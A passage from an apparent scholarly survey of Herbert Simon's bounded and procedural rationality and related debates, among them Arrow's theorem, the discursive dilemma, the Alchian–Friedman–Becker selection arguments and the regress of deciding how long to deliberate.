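Their simulation has 10 decision-makers, 10 choices and 20 problems, and runs for 20 periods. Each choice requires energy from the people working on it, and each problem attached to it increases the amount required. Sometimes the participants put in enough energy to deal with the problems. They may also decide quickly, before any problems have arrived, or find a decision easy because the problems have moved to another choice. In the last two cases, which were common in the simulation, the organisation makes a decision without solving any problems. Solving problems was the usual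 way of deciding only when there was little work to do or when problems could not easily move.

An organisation like this is bad at attaining goals, though it still makes decisions and solves some problems. The simulation shows that such a process can produce familiar kinds of muddle, but not that real universities work this way. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts argued in 2001 that the simulation does not even match the authors' own description of an anarchy, since the simulated decision-makers move from choice to choice in packs.

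### Firms and markets as ways to save knowledge

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered pieces, which no central planner could collect. A market can use this knowledge without a committee. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know about the mine.

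Simon admired this argument because it rests on how little people can know and compute, rather than on a claim that markets reach an optimum. But he thought it was incomplete, since organisations also let people act on local knowledge. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he proposed calling modern industrial societies organisational economies instead of market economies. In a passage of the paper reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020), he imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that reveals social structures. Firms appear as solid green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Simon expected the visitor to notice mainly the green areas.

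Simon estimated that roughly 80% of economic activity in the United States takes place inside businesses and other organisations. The estimate classifies activity by where it happens, so all of a car worker's day counts as inside the firm, even though the price of cars affects how many the firm makes and whether the worker has a job. It therefore shows that people at work mostly coordinate with colleagues by means other than prices, but not whether those means matter more than prices do.

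March and Simon had looked for a harder test in 1958. They reasoned that if markets have the greatest advantage where matters are most complex, a war economy should rely on prices more than a peacetime one, but governments at war do the reverse. They drew on Ely Devons, an economist who had helped plan British aircraft production in the Second World War. The planners could not put a price on what another bomber would contribute to victory. They couldn't handle all the details centrally either, so they decentralised without prices, delegating decisions to largely self-contained units. Fiori (2010), in *Is H.A. Simon a Theoretician of Decentralized Planning?*, finds the test partly unconvincing because March and Simon never showed that a war economy is more complex than a peacetime one, and they relied on a single country. Wartime also gives a government one overriding goal, which an economy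 does not normally have.

Simon's reasons for expecting firms to do better in some conditions are more persuasive. A widget company has to forecast next year's demand. If the production department expects to sell 10,000 and the marketing department prepares to sell 15,000, the company will either disappoint customers or waste money on advertising. Both departments do better with one shared forecast, even a mediocre one. Simon thought local decisions and prices were likely to work better when the uncertainty consists of many separate facts about many separate markets. There is more to gain from settling the assumptions centrally when one large event would push every department in the same direction. A manager can also stop departments from trying to guess each other's plans, while firms in a market have to guess what other firms will do.

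Economists of the "new institutional" school, such as Oliver Williamson, explained firms by the costs of making and enforcing contracts. In their view, employees act in their own interest, so a firm has to reward and supervise them. Simon replied that no organisation could survive on the effort that rewards and supervision alone can extract, and that much of the rest comes from loyalty. He gave an evolutionary argument for why people would be loyal, though it doesn't measure how much loyalty any firm has. People who readily accept advice from their group gain a benefit *d*, because most of the advice is good. Some of it helps the group but leaves them worse off by *c*. If *d* is larger than *c*, they still do better than people who accept no advice. Someone who took only the useful advice would do better still, but Simon argued that people with limited rationality often can't tell which advice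 that is.

In *What Simon Says*, Naidu contrasts Simon's emphasis on authority, loyalty and expectations with economists' habit of explaining organisations by optimisation and efficiency. Simon acknowledged that nobody can prove optimality theorems for hierarchies like those economists have proved for ideal markets. He added that this does not make real firms less efficient than real markets, which aren't ideal either.

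### Majorities that go round in circles

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody is in charge of the organisation. Boards, cabinets and partnerships often decide by voting, and then they may be unable to meet even the modest standard of consistency. Suppose three directors rank three plans for a struggling subsidiary.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Expand | Hold | Sell |
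| **Director B** | Hold | Sell | Expand |
| **Director C** | Sell | Expand | Hold |

A majority of the three directors prefers expanding to holding (A and C), holding to selling (A and B), and selling to expanding (B and C). Each director's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

If the board votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. For example, if the first vote is between expanding and holding, expanding wins and then loses to selling.

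If all rankings are equally likely, three voters ranking three options produce a cycle 5.6% of the time, and the figure approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows. Real preferences are seldom so random. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters cannot produce a majority cycle if the options lie along a line and each voter prefers nearer options to farther ones on either side of their favourite. Only Director C breaks that pattern here, by preferring both extremes to the middle.

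In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem, in the version that is now standard, concerns any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people into a group ranking of three or more options. It asks for four things besides a complete and transitive group ranking:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
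- **Pareto condition:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule for a finite group meets all of these conditions. The proof works by shrinking a decisive set, which is a set of people whose shared preferences the group always adopts. The whole board is decisive by the Pareto condition. Suppose that A and B together are decisive and that the three rankings are those in the table. A and B both prefer holding to selling, so the group does too. If the group ranks holding above expanding, it sides with B alone against A and C. If it does not, transitivity puts expanding above selling, and the group sides with A alone against B and C.

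By independence, whoever prevailed on that pair would prevail whenever the members split the same way on it, whatever they thought of the third option. A similar argument extends that power to every pair, so one of the two directors is decisive alone. In a larger group, one can keep splitting any decisive set in the same way until only one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

A group must therefore give up at least one of these conditions or use more information than its members' rankings contain. A firm that leaves the ranking to its chief executive is consistent because it has given up non-dictatorship. Scoring methods, such as giving three points for a first choice and two for a second, give up independence, since adding or removing a hopeless option can change the winner. Simon's 1955 rule for groups, which accepts any option that every member finds satisfactory, uses additional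 information: each member's aspiration level. But it treats two satisfactory options as equal even if every member prefers the same one, so it breaks the Pareto condition.

### Agreeing on the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Voting can also produce contradictions when there is nothing to rank. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a smaller rival if and only if the rival is worth its price and the company can afford the loan.

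| | Worth the price? | Can afford the loan? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the "discursive dilemma".

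Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that methods other than majority voting also fail. They considered a group judging two propositions, their conjunction and the negations of all three. They required a rule that accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, gives every member equal weight, and treats every proposition alike, so that the group's verdict on each depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition. No such rule always gives complete and consistent judgements.

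The three directors show why. If the rule treats people and propositions alike, only the number of supporters can matter. "It is worth the price" has two supporters, "we can afford the loan" has two, and "it is not the case that both are true" also has two. The group must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. If the group rejects them, it denies each premise, but by rejecting the third proposition it must also accept that both premises are true. A similar count produces a contradiction for any larger odd number of members. With an even number, a tie on a single proposition is enough to cause the problem, because the rule must treat the proposition and its negation alike.

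The simplest solution is to treat the premises and the conclusion differently. The board can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, but then it buys the rival even though two of the three directors oppose the purchase. Or it can vote only on the conclusion, but then it refuses to buy without agreed reasons. Voting on the premises also encourages tactical voting, since Director 2 could block the purchase by pretending to think the price is too high.

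Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each director is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently of the others. If both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to the right decision 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 70% of the time. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises is right 91% of the time and voting on the conclusion 93%. A board that fears missing a good purchase more than making a bad one should vote on the premises.

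List and Pettit built on this result in *Group Agency* (2011). They argued that a group can be a rational agent in its own right if it forms goals and beliefs, acts on them and keeps them reasonably consistent. The theorem shows that it can't do this by following the majority on every question. It might instead take a vote, check the result against what it has already decided, and revise one or the other. It can also assign different premises to different people, with engineers judging whether a machine will work and accountants whether the company can afford it. The organisation Simon described in 1947 assembles decisions from premises supplied by its specialists in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

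Others hold that only individuals decide. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected to Arrow that calling a group rational or irrational treats it as a living thing separate from its members. He saw no reason to expect consistent rankings from a group, and thought shifting majorities could be healthy because they keep any one majority from ruling permanently. More recently, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig has argued that statements about what a corporation does can be analysed as statements about what people do in their roles.

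List and Pettit accept part of this. They hold that the members' attitudes and the group's organisation together determine everything the group thinks. They add that the group's view on a question cannot be inferred from the members' views on that question alone. The board that votes on premises buys a company that most of its directors think it should not buy. An individualist can fully explain this in terms of three people and a voting rule. But a bank deciding whether to lend the board money needs to know whether the board will stand by its past judgements, and asking each director whether to buy would give the wrong answer.

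## The argument that competition makes individual limits irrelevant, 1950 to 1964

The department-store buyer who divided every cost by 0.6 was following a rule, and Simon thought most economic decisions were like that. Many economists were ready to agree but kept the maximising model. They defended it with three separate arguments, which later writers often merged: that competition removes firms with poor results, that economists should test a theory by its predictions, and that limited budgets make demand orderly whatever consumers are thinking.

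### Survival without foresight

The American economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by agreeing with the critics that managers who face uncertainty cannot maximise profit, because each action has several possible outcomes. Suppose one product will earn either nothing or 300, with equal chances, and another either 100 or 140. The first earns more on average, but nobody can know beforehand which will earn more. A manager may have good reasons to prefer one of them, but cannot choose between them simply by maximising profit.

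Alchian looked at which firms survive instead of what their managers intend. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whether those results come from calculation, habit or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Only the travellers on that road can keep going, so an observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will be there instead, even if no traveller switches roads.

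He applied this to a dispute about wages. Suppose every businessman tells a researcher that he would not change his workforce if wages rose. One workshop uses ten workers and two machines to make a batch of goods, and another uses five workers and five machines to make the same batch. A worker costs 10 per batch and a machine 20, so the batch costs 140 in the first workshop and 150 in the second. If the wage rises to 15, the costs become 190 and 175. If customers pay 180 for a batch, the first workshop eventually closes. The industry then uses fewer workers per machine, as the textbook predicts, although both owners told the truth.

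The surviving workshop need not be a good one. A third design, with four workers and four machines, would make the batch for 140 at the new wage, but competition cannot select it if nobody has tried it. Alchian compared business to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Survival shows only that a firm did better than its actual rivals, possibly through luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its two players are level again. Alchian reported that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, though the standard formula gives nearer 80. A firm's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started.

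Alchian thought that managers mostly copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than acting at random. His examples include conventional mark-ups like the buyer's. But if every store has copied the same mark-up, competition cannot select a better one.

Economists have read Alchian's paper in opposite ways. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists regard it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation. In the account on Econlib, an economics reference site, Alchian held that the surviving firms are those that "came close to maximizing profits". That is stronger than what he wrote, since he warned that an economist who expects firms to converge on the best action "may be pushing his luck too far".

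### Firms that behave as if they maximised

Milton Friedman, of the University of Chicago, made the stronger claim in a 1953 essay on method. He argued that people who called the maximising firm unrealistic were applying the wrong test. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts very well how long a compact ball takes to fall from a roof through air, but it fails badly for a feather. People find out where the formula works by dropping things, because they can't work it out from the air pressure alone. Friedman said that firms similarly behave as if they knew their costs and demand and had calculated the most profitable choice, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if solving the equations of motion. He thought asking businessmen how they decide was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

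This argument about evidence does not depend on competition, which Friedman brought in to explain why the predictions should succeed. He argued that whatever drives a firm's behaviour, whether "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", the firm prospers when that behaviour matches profit maximisation and loses resources when it does not. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, contrasts this with Alchian's milder version, which needed the survivors only to be better than their rivals, whereas Friedman's needed them to be close to the best possible.

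The department store is an awkward case for Friedman's test. Cyert, March and Moore's program predicted most of the store's prices to the cent, whereas a maximising model would need an estimate of demand for every item before it could predict any price. Friedman had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that a rival theory must predict as wide a range of things as the one it replaces, and the program covered only one department. But he also admitted that the maximising model's many past successes were very hard to document. Simon later observed that economists who insist that everyone maximises become satisficers when they judge their own theories, since Friedman asked only for predictions that are good enough.

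### Consumers who choose at random

Economists predict that people in a market buy less of a good when its price rises. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that this prediction holds even if none of them are maximisers. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, describe the two kinds of consumer he used: impulsive consumers, who spend their whole budget on a random combination of goods, and inert consumers, who keep buying what they bought before as long as they can afford it.

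An impulsive consumer has 100 to spend on bread and wine, and a unit of wine costs 1. The combinations that use up the money form a straight line, and the consumer is equally likely to pick any point on it. If bread also costs 1, the consumer buys between 0 and 100 units of it, and 50 on average. If bread costs 2, the consumer can buy at most 50 units, and the average is 25. The average is always 100 divided by twice the price of bread.

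Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated this in a spreadsheet with 43 consumers.

| Price | Average purchase in theory | Average purchase in Peck's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 42.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

Individual consumers behave much less regularly than the averages. Of the 14 consumers whose purchases Peck lists, four bought less when the price fell from 2 to 1. In theory, a quarter of random consumers will do so. The market as a whole nevertheless behaves like a single consumer with stable tastes who always spends half the budget on each good. Peck (2006) derives a similar result for any random rule, even if some points on the budget line are more likely than others, provided that the average share of the budget spent on bread does not change with the price. That average share then replaces one half.

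Becker's result holds even when consumers are compensated for the higher price. Suppose the price of bread rises from 1 to 2, and a consumer who had bought 50 units of each good gets 50 more to spend, just enough to buy the same things again. A random choice from the new budget of 150 averages 37.5 units of bread, which is still less than 50. One time in three, this consumer will buy more than 50 units, which is inconsistent because they could have afforded that combination before the price rise and chose a different one. Inert consumers also buy less bread on average, but for a different reason. If they all receive the same compensation, those who used to buy more than 50 units can no longer afford their old combination and have to cut back, while the others buy what they bought before.

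Becker's result for consumers comes entirely from the budget. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog essay on his paper, points out that his account of producers is similar but relies on losses. Firms cannot lose money forever, and more ways of producing a good cover their costs when its price is high, so supply rises with price even if no firm maximises. *Of Microfoundations* concludes that these regularities come from the institutions of a market economy and are compatible with many kinds of individual behaviour.

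Becker's model predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. If the average share of spending stays fixed, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 9%, whether the good is salt or foreign holidays. In 1962 the Austrian-school economist Israel Kirzner objected that the model shows how consumers respond to prices but not where the prices come from or why they should move towards a level that clears the market. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, treats Becker as a forerunner of simulations in which random traders set prices themselves.

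### The same demand curve and half the bread

A market can have an orderly demand curve even when people are not getting what they want. Suppose each consumer has 100 to spend, and half care only about bread while the other half care only about wine. If everyone chooses rationally, the bread lovers spend all their money on bread, so average demand for bread is 100 divided by twice its price. If everyone chooses at random, average demand is the same. An economist who saw only prices and total sales could not tell these markets apart. But in the random market, the average bread lover gets half as much bread as they could have bought, plus wine that is of no use to them. A bread lover and a wine lover could both gain by swapping, so the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

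Economists commonly use demand curves to estimate how much buyers gain from a purchase, assuming that people's choices reflect what they value. Orderly demand seemed to support this assumption, but Becker's argument removes that support. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer conclude that a market can be orderly without being optimal, though Becker did not draw this conclusion himself and wanted to defend the usual way of doing economics. Friedman's own rules also support their conclusion. He wrote that a hypothesis which works for one purpose may not work for another, and predicting sales is a different purpose from measuring welfare.

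Becker's defenders can still say that maximisation is a convenient assumption that does not harm the predictions. *Of Microfoundations* replies that being superfluous is a strange reason for keeping an assumption, since one could equally well assume that utility is purple. Experimenters found a better use for Becker's randomly choosing consumers, as a benchmark. If people's choices are no more consistent than random ones, the experiment does not support rational choice. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments on demand that used random choice as the rival hypothesis, and judges the "as if" defence weak.

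### What selection would need

Friedman's selection argument assumes that success this year makes a firm's profitable behaviour more common next year. That isn't true of a firm that acts at random. It may happen to choose the most profitable price one year, then choose a terrible one the next, when it has more money. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Sidney Winter (1964) asked what conditions would make selection produce the behaviour of profit-maximising firms.

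The argument holds only under several conditions. Firms need lasting habits, so that there is something to select. Profitable firms have to expand, which they will not do if the owners are content with their size and spend the profits. Some firm must already have tried the best method. Circumstances must also stay the same long enough for the better firms to take over, which can be very slow. Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms that earn 10% a year and half to firms that earn 8%, and all of them reinvest everything. After ten years the better firms own about 55% of the capital, and after 50 years about 71%. If new technology changed which method was best every decade, the industry would never get near the optimum.

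Later research described how selection can favour weaker firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme. The best results then increasingly come from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. It also reports William Barnett's finding that large organisations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, so the large survivors tend to be weaker competitors. Organizations and Markets' *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) raises the possibility that rivals copy an efficient pioneer so quickly that the pioneer fails. Kiyohiko Nishimura and colleagues tested selection directly on Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998 and found that during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997 some efficient firms closed while inefficient ones survived,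 mainly among recent entrants.

### Climbing the nearest hill

Selection may stop far short of the best arrangement even if it rewards every improvement. Simon illustrated this objection in *The Sciences of the Artificial* with the landscape of California. Every small hill is a local maximum, higher than the ground around it, but only Mount Whitney is the global maximum. A walker who always goes uphill may end up on Nob Hill in San Francisco.

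Alchian had recognized in 1950 that trial and error may not find the best position. He described a near-sighted grasshopper that can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. Trial and error finds the best position only if every step toward it is an improvement and each trial can be compared with the alternatives. A firm whose sales improve after it changes its advertising often cannot tell whether the advertising or the economy was responsible. Alchian thought the available evidence was overwhelmingly against these conditions holding in economic life.

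Simon's example was the change from English to metric measures. A society that knew both systems and was starting afresh would surely choose metric, but one that already uses inches may never find it worthwhile to switch. Suppose switching costs 100 now and saves 4 a year forever. At an interest rate of 5%, the savings are worth 80 today, so even a planner with perfect foresight would keep inches. At 3%, they are worth 133, so the planner would switch, but an evolutionary process that accepts only changes with an immediate payoff would not. Only the second case shows evolution being short-sighted, because in the first, keeping inches is the best choice given the society's history.

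The difficulty grows when firms adapt to one another. A workshop that makes bolts in inches and customers whose machines take inch bolts are well suited to each other. Neither gains by changing alone, even if both would gain by changing together. Simon concluded that one can understand such a system only by knowing its history.

Winter and Richard Nelson later built a theory on this view in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms follow routines, search for better ones, and grow or shrink with their profits. Nelson and Winter noted that, unlike in biology, one firm can copy another's successful routine. Copying spreads good methods faster than the growth of good firms alone, but it does not help firms find untried methods. In a retrospective essay, *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter acknowledged that this programme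 had influenced management and organisational research more than economics.

The defenders of the maximising model showed that some market regularities do not require rational individuals. (In the 1970s, theorists took up the separate question of whether rational individuals are enough to guarantee such regularities.) An economist can predict that a petrol tax will reduce sales of petrol without assuming that drivers maximise anything. But the economist needs evidence about the drivers and oil companies themselves to say how much worse off the tax makes drivers, or to conclude that the surviving companies waste nothing, because sales can fall and companies can survive despite a great deal of error and waste.

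## Procedural rationality and the limits of computation, from 1972

Friedman and Alchian had judged firms by their results, which let economists ignore how people make decisions. Simon answered in the 1970s that for many problems neither a person nor a computer can find the best result. For such problems, a theory that describes only the best result doesn't help a manager decide, and economists have little reason to expect the manager to reach that result.

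In *Theories of Bounded Rationality* (1972), Simon distinguished three difficulties in making a choice. People may be unsure of an action's consequences, they may not know all their options, or they may know everything relevant and still be unable to work out the best choice. More information can help with the first two but not the third. Simon developed the argument, mostly through examples, in a 1976 paper on substantive and procedural rationality and in two 1978 lectures.

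### Problems with and without a computable answer

The problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet has one best answer and an efficient way to find it. In 1945 George Stigler looked for that diet among 77 foods without any method guaranteed to find it. His answer consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried beans, and cost $39.93 a year. Two years later, clerks with desk calculators tried the new simplex method, which moves from one combination of foods to a cheaper one until no neighbouring combination is cheaper. In this kind of problem, that last combination is the cheapest possible. The clerks needed about 120 working days between them to find a diet costing $39.69, which showed that Stigler's was within 1% of the cheapest, though he had no way of knowing that when he chose it.

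A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities has a much harder problem. He could find it by measuring every possible trip. The table shows how long this would take a computer that checks a billion trips a second.

| Cities | Possible round trips | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 25 | 3 × 10²³ | 10 million years |
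| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 140 trillion years |

Simon wrote that this explosion exceeds the capacity of computers "present and prospective". He concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient procedures for finding good routes, since prescribing a best route is pointless if nobody can find it.

Simon used chess as his main example in 1972 because the players have no uncertainty about the rules or the position. In principle, one could start from every finished game and work backwards, labelling each earlier position as a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. A player with the complete list could look up each move instead of thinking. But the mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. In *The game of chess*, Simon and Schaeffer (1992) concluded that the only nontrivial theory of chess is a theory of how to choose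 moves with limited computing power.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and Simon's own group had already found that strong chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. They remember a great many common patterns of pieces and how to respond to them, and they stop searching when a move looks good enough. Simon thought this stock of patterns explained how a master can win many games at once while spending a few seconds on each move, and he suspected that experienced executives' "intuition" works the same way.

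In sequence-guessing experiments, people miss the best strategy even though it takes almost no computation. An experimenter shows a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and pays people for each correct prediction. Someone who always says X is right 70% of the time. Most people instead say X about 70% of the time and O about 30%. Their X guesses are right 70% of the time and their O guesses 30%, so overall they are right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only people Simon knew of who didn't do this were some expert game theorists at RAND.

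Simon's explanation was that people treat the sequence as if it had a pattern and try to extend it. By the standard of substantive rationality, they are wrong. Whether their procedure is bad depends on where else they use it, because looking for patterns works in sequences that have them, and the experimenter has chosen one that doesn't. But the procedure is harder to justify after people have seen several hundred symbols without finding a pattern.

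Simon also cited experiments on how people revise their estimates when they get new evidence. In some, people changed their estimates far less than probability theory requires, and in others they ignored what they already knew. In his lecture to the American Economic Association, he described a field study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues of property owners in flood-prone areas. Whether the owners bought flood insurance depended much more on their own experience of floods than on the risks and the price.

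### An exact answer to a simpler problem, or a good enough one

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described two ways businesses can handle problems of this kind. One is to simplify the problem until its best answer can be computed. The other is to keep more of the real detail and look for an answer that is good enough. He associated the first with operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions that developed during the Second World War, and the second with artificial intelligence, whose programs searched selectively using rules of thumb. He thought neither was better in general, and he called both satisficing, since the best answer to a simplified problem is at most a satisfactory answer to the real one.

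Simon had helped develop an example of the first approach with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, and they published it as a book in 1960. A factory has to decide each month how much to produce. If it follows every rise and fall in orders, it keeps hiring and dismissing workers. If it holds production steady, it piles up stock in some months and runs short in others. This month's decision also affects next month's, because unsold stock carries over. A general method would have to examine every combination of circumstances the factory might face. With five products and 100 possible stock levels for each, there are 10 billion combinations a month.

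The four authors made the problem computable by assuming that costs are quadratic, so doubling a deviation quadruples its cost. A one-month version shows why this helps. The factory made 800 units last month and expects orders for 1,000. Let the cost of changing production be the square of the change, and the cost of having too much or too little be the square of the gap between production and orders. If the factory makes *P* units and orders turn out to be *S*, the total cost is (*P* − 800)² + (*P* − *S*)².

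The manager doesn't know *S*, but the average value of (*P* − *S*)² is (*P* − 1,000)² plus the variance of orders, which measures how widely they are spread. The variance is the same whatever the factory produces, so it doesn't affect the choice. The best *P* is 900, halfway between 800 and 1,000. If changing production were more expensive, the answer would be closer to 800, but it would still be a weighted average of last month's production and expected orders. Planning for many months involves a set of linear equations, which only have to be solved once. The manager can then put each month's figures into the resulting formula.

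With other kinds of cost, the manager needs much more information. If each unsold unit costs 1, each missed sale costs 9 and changing production is free, the factory should make enough to meet all its orders 90% of the time. That means making 1,080 units if orders are equally likely to be anywhere from 900 to 1,100, and 1,400 units if the range is 500 to 1,500. Expected orders are 1,000 in both cases, so the manager has to know the whole distribution.

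The simplification has a price, since the quadratic formula treats a shortage of 100 units as exactly as bad as a surplus of 100. Simon did not believe that real costs were quadratic. He thought many were close enough for the rule to give good decisions, and said that users had to check this in each case before relying on it. (Muth's theory of rational expectations, which Simon criticised, uses the same convenient property.)

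Neither approach works for some decisions because nobody knows the basic quantities. Simon once chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that advised Congress on car emissions. In theory, one weighs the cost of cleaner engines against the value of the lives and health they save to find the best level of control. But the committee knew the cost only to within a factor of about three, and knew even less about how emissions affect the air and how the air affects health. Simon said that reasonable people still reach reasonable conclusions in such cases, but admitted that we hardly know whether their procedures have any merit beyond being better than drawing lots.

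Limited computing power also changes the value of information. Free information never harms an agent who can process everything, but Simon pointed out that early computer systems for managers flooded them with trivial data and distracted them from what mattered. He applied the point to governments, which can fight fires and pave roads at the same time but can give full attention to only one or a few major new policies at once. A government that looks at one problem in isolation may burn coal to save oil and forget the sulphur in the air. So for Simon, a government's rationality depends partly on the order in which it takes up problems.

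### A theory of procedures

Barros regards procedural rationality as Simon's positive theory and bounded rationality mainly as his criticism of the economists. Barros also points out that the main parts of the positive theory are older than its name. Simon had described search and satisficing by 1956, and he gathered them under the new term in 1976. Simon wrote in his autobiography that the case for bounded rationality had been largely negative and had offered little more than hints about what should replace the economists' theory.

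The critical term, "bounded rationality", nevertheless became far more popular than "procedural rationality". Barros suggests that its vagueness helped, because anyone who rejected the perfectly rational agent could use it without accepting Simon's alternative. The Nobel prize probably also helped, since use of the term rose sharply between 1975 and 1980. Simon continued to use both terms and seldom distinguished between them.

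A theory of procedures is bound to be untidy. Simon expected it to resemble molecular biology, with its long catalogue of mechanisms, more than Newton's laws. It also has to change as people learn better procedures. He thought that formal methods for deciding when and how much to reorder had helped American firms cut their stocks, so a description of how firms managed stock earlier would no longer apply.

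Simon argued that a theory of bounded rationality could sometimes explain facts about the whole economy with fewer assumptions. Chief executives' pay rises with the size of the company, but much more slowly. In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that economists had derived this from profit maximisation only by making very particular assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed. His own model assumed only that, by custom, managers earn a fixed multiple of what their immediate subordinates earn. If every manager has five subordinates and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them, a company five times as large has one more layer of management and pays its head 50% more. The model does not explain why the multiple is 1.5, and a defender of maximisation could say that competition sets it.

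### Deciding how long to think

Stigler's treatment of search suggests a way to treat all this as maximisation. The agent counts the time spent thinking as a cost and chooses the best amount of thinking. For example, suppose someone will win 100 for choosing the better of two options. A quick guess is right 60% of the time. An hour's calculation raises that to 90% but costs 20. The calculation is worth 90 − 20 = 70 on average and the guess is worth 60, so the agent should calculate.

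To use this argument, however, the agent has to know the 60%, the 90% and the 20. Estimating them takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to put into the estimates. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that in daily life people stop at some point, and that the difficulty is to explain what makes it rational to stop. Savage feared a paradox when he wrote about betting on a digit of π, and this regress is one form it could take.

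Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, offered a mathematical answer. In his example, an agent can take $100 or an unknown amount, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent has all the facts needed to determine the amount but doesn't know what follows from them. Lipman treats this as uncertainty, so the agent regards both answers as possible, even though one is logically impossible. Besides choosing right away, the agent could test the number on a computer or buy a book on how to test numbers. Someone who knows that only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime could take the gamble without any test, as long as nobody deliberately chose a prime.

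Each of these new options brings its own uncertainty, such as how long the test will take, and that uncertainty creates further options for resolving it. Lipman proved that this expansion ends if it continues far enough, which may mean beyond any ordinary infinite sequence. At that point the list contains every option the agent perceives, including every way of thinking further, and generates no new ones. The agent then takes the option that seems best.

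The proof shows that an economist can consistently model a limited agent as choosing the best procedure. The infinite sequence exists only in the economist's construction, and the agent does not go through it, so the result does not help a person decide whether to think for another hour. The result also depends on describing correctly how the agent sees every option, and Lipman says that this description is the key to modelling limited rationality. If economists can adjust the description freely, they can make any choice look like the one the agent perceived as best.

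The economist John Conlisk agreed that deliberation takes effort and that economists should account for it, but he took the more practical view that a model has to stop the regress at some level by assuming a rule of thumb that nobody has optimised. Simon took a similar position in 1976. He accepted that satisficing could be formally described as optimisation that accounts for the effort of computation, but he thought the main task was to devise procedures that people could carry out.

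Philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify stopping. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses two strategies. One is to relax the standard, so that a rational choice need not be the best available. The other is to call behaviour rational if it comes from rational deliberation, which is close to Simon's definition of procedural rationality. The second strategy still needs an account of when deliberation is rational, and the regress can start again there. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin uses the regress to question whether an agent who optimises is rational, as even Simon's followers usually assume.

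People can often judge a stopping rule by its record, unless the decision comes only once. A doctor who always orders a second test after a doubtful first one can compare results over several hundred patients without calculating the value of further thought for each. The designer of a machine can similarly compare programs in advance, an approach that artificial intelligence researchers later took up.

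### Hard problems and loose standards

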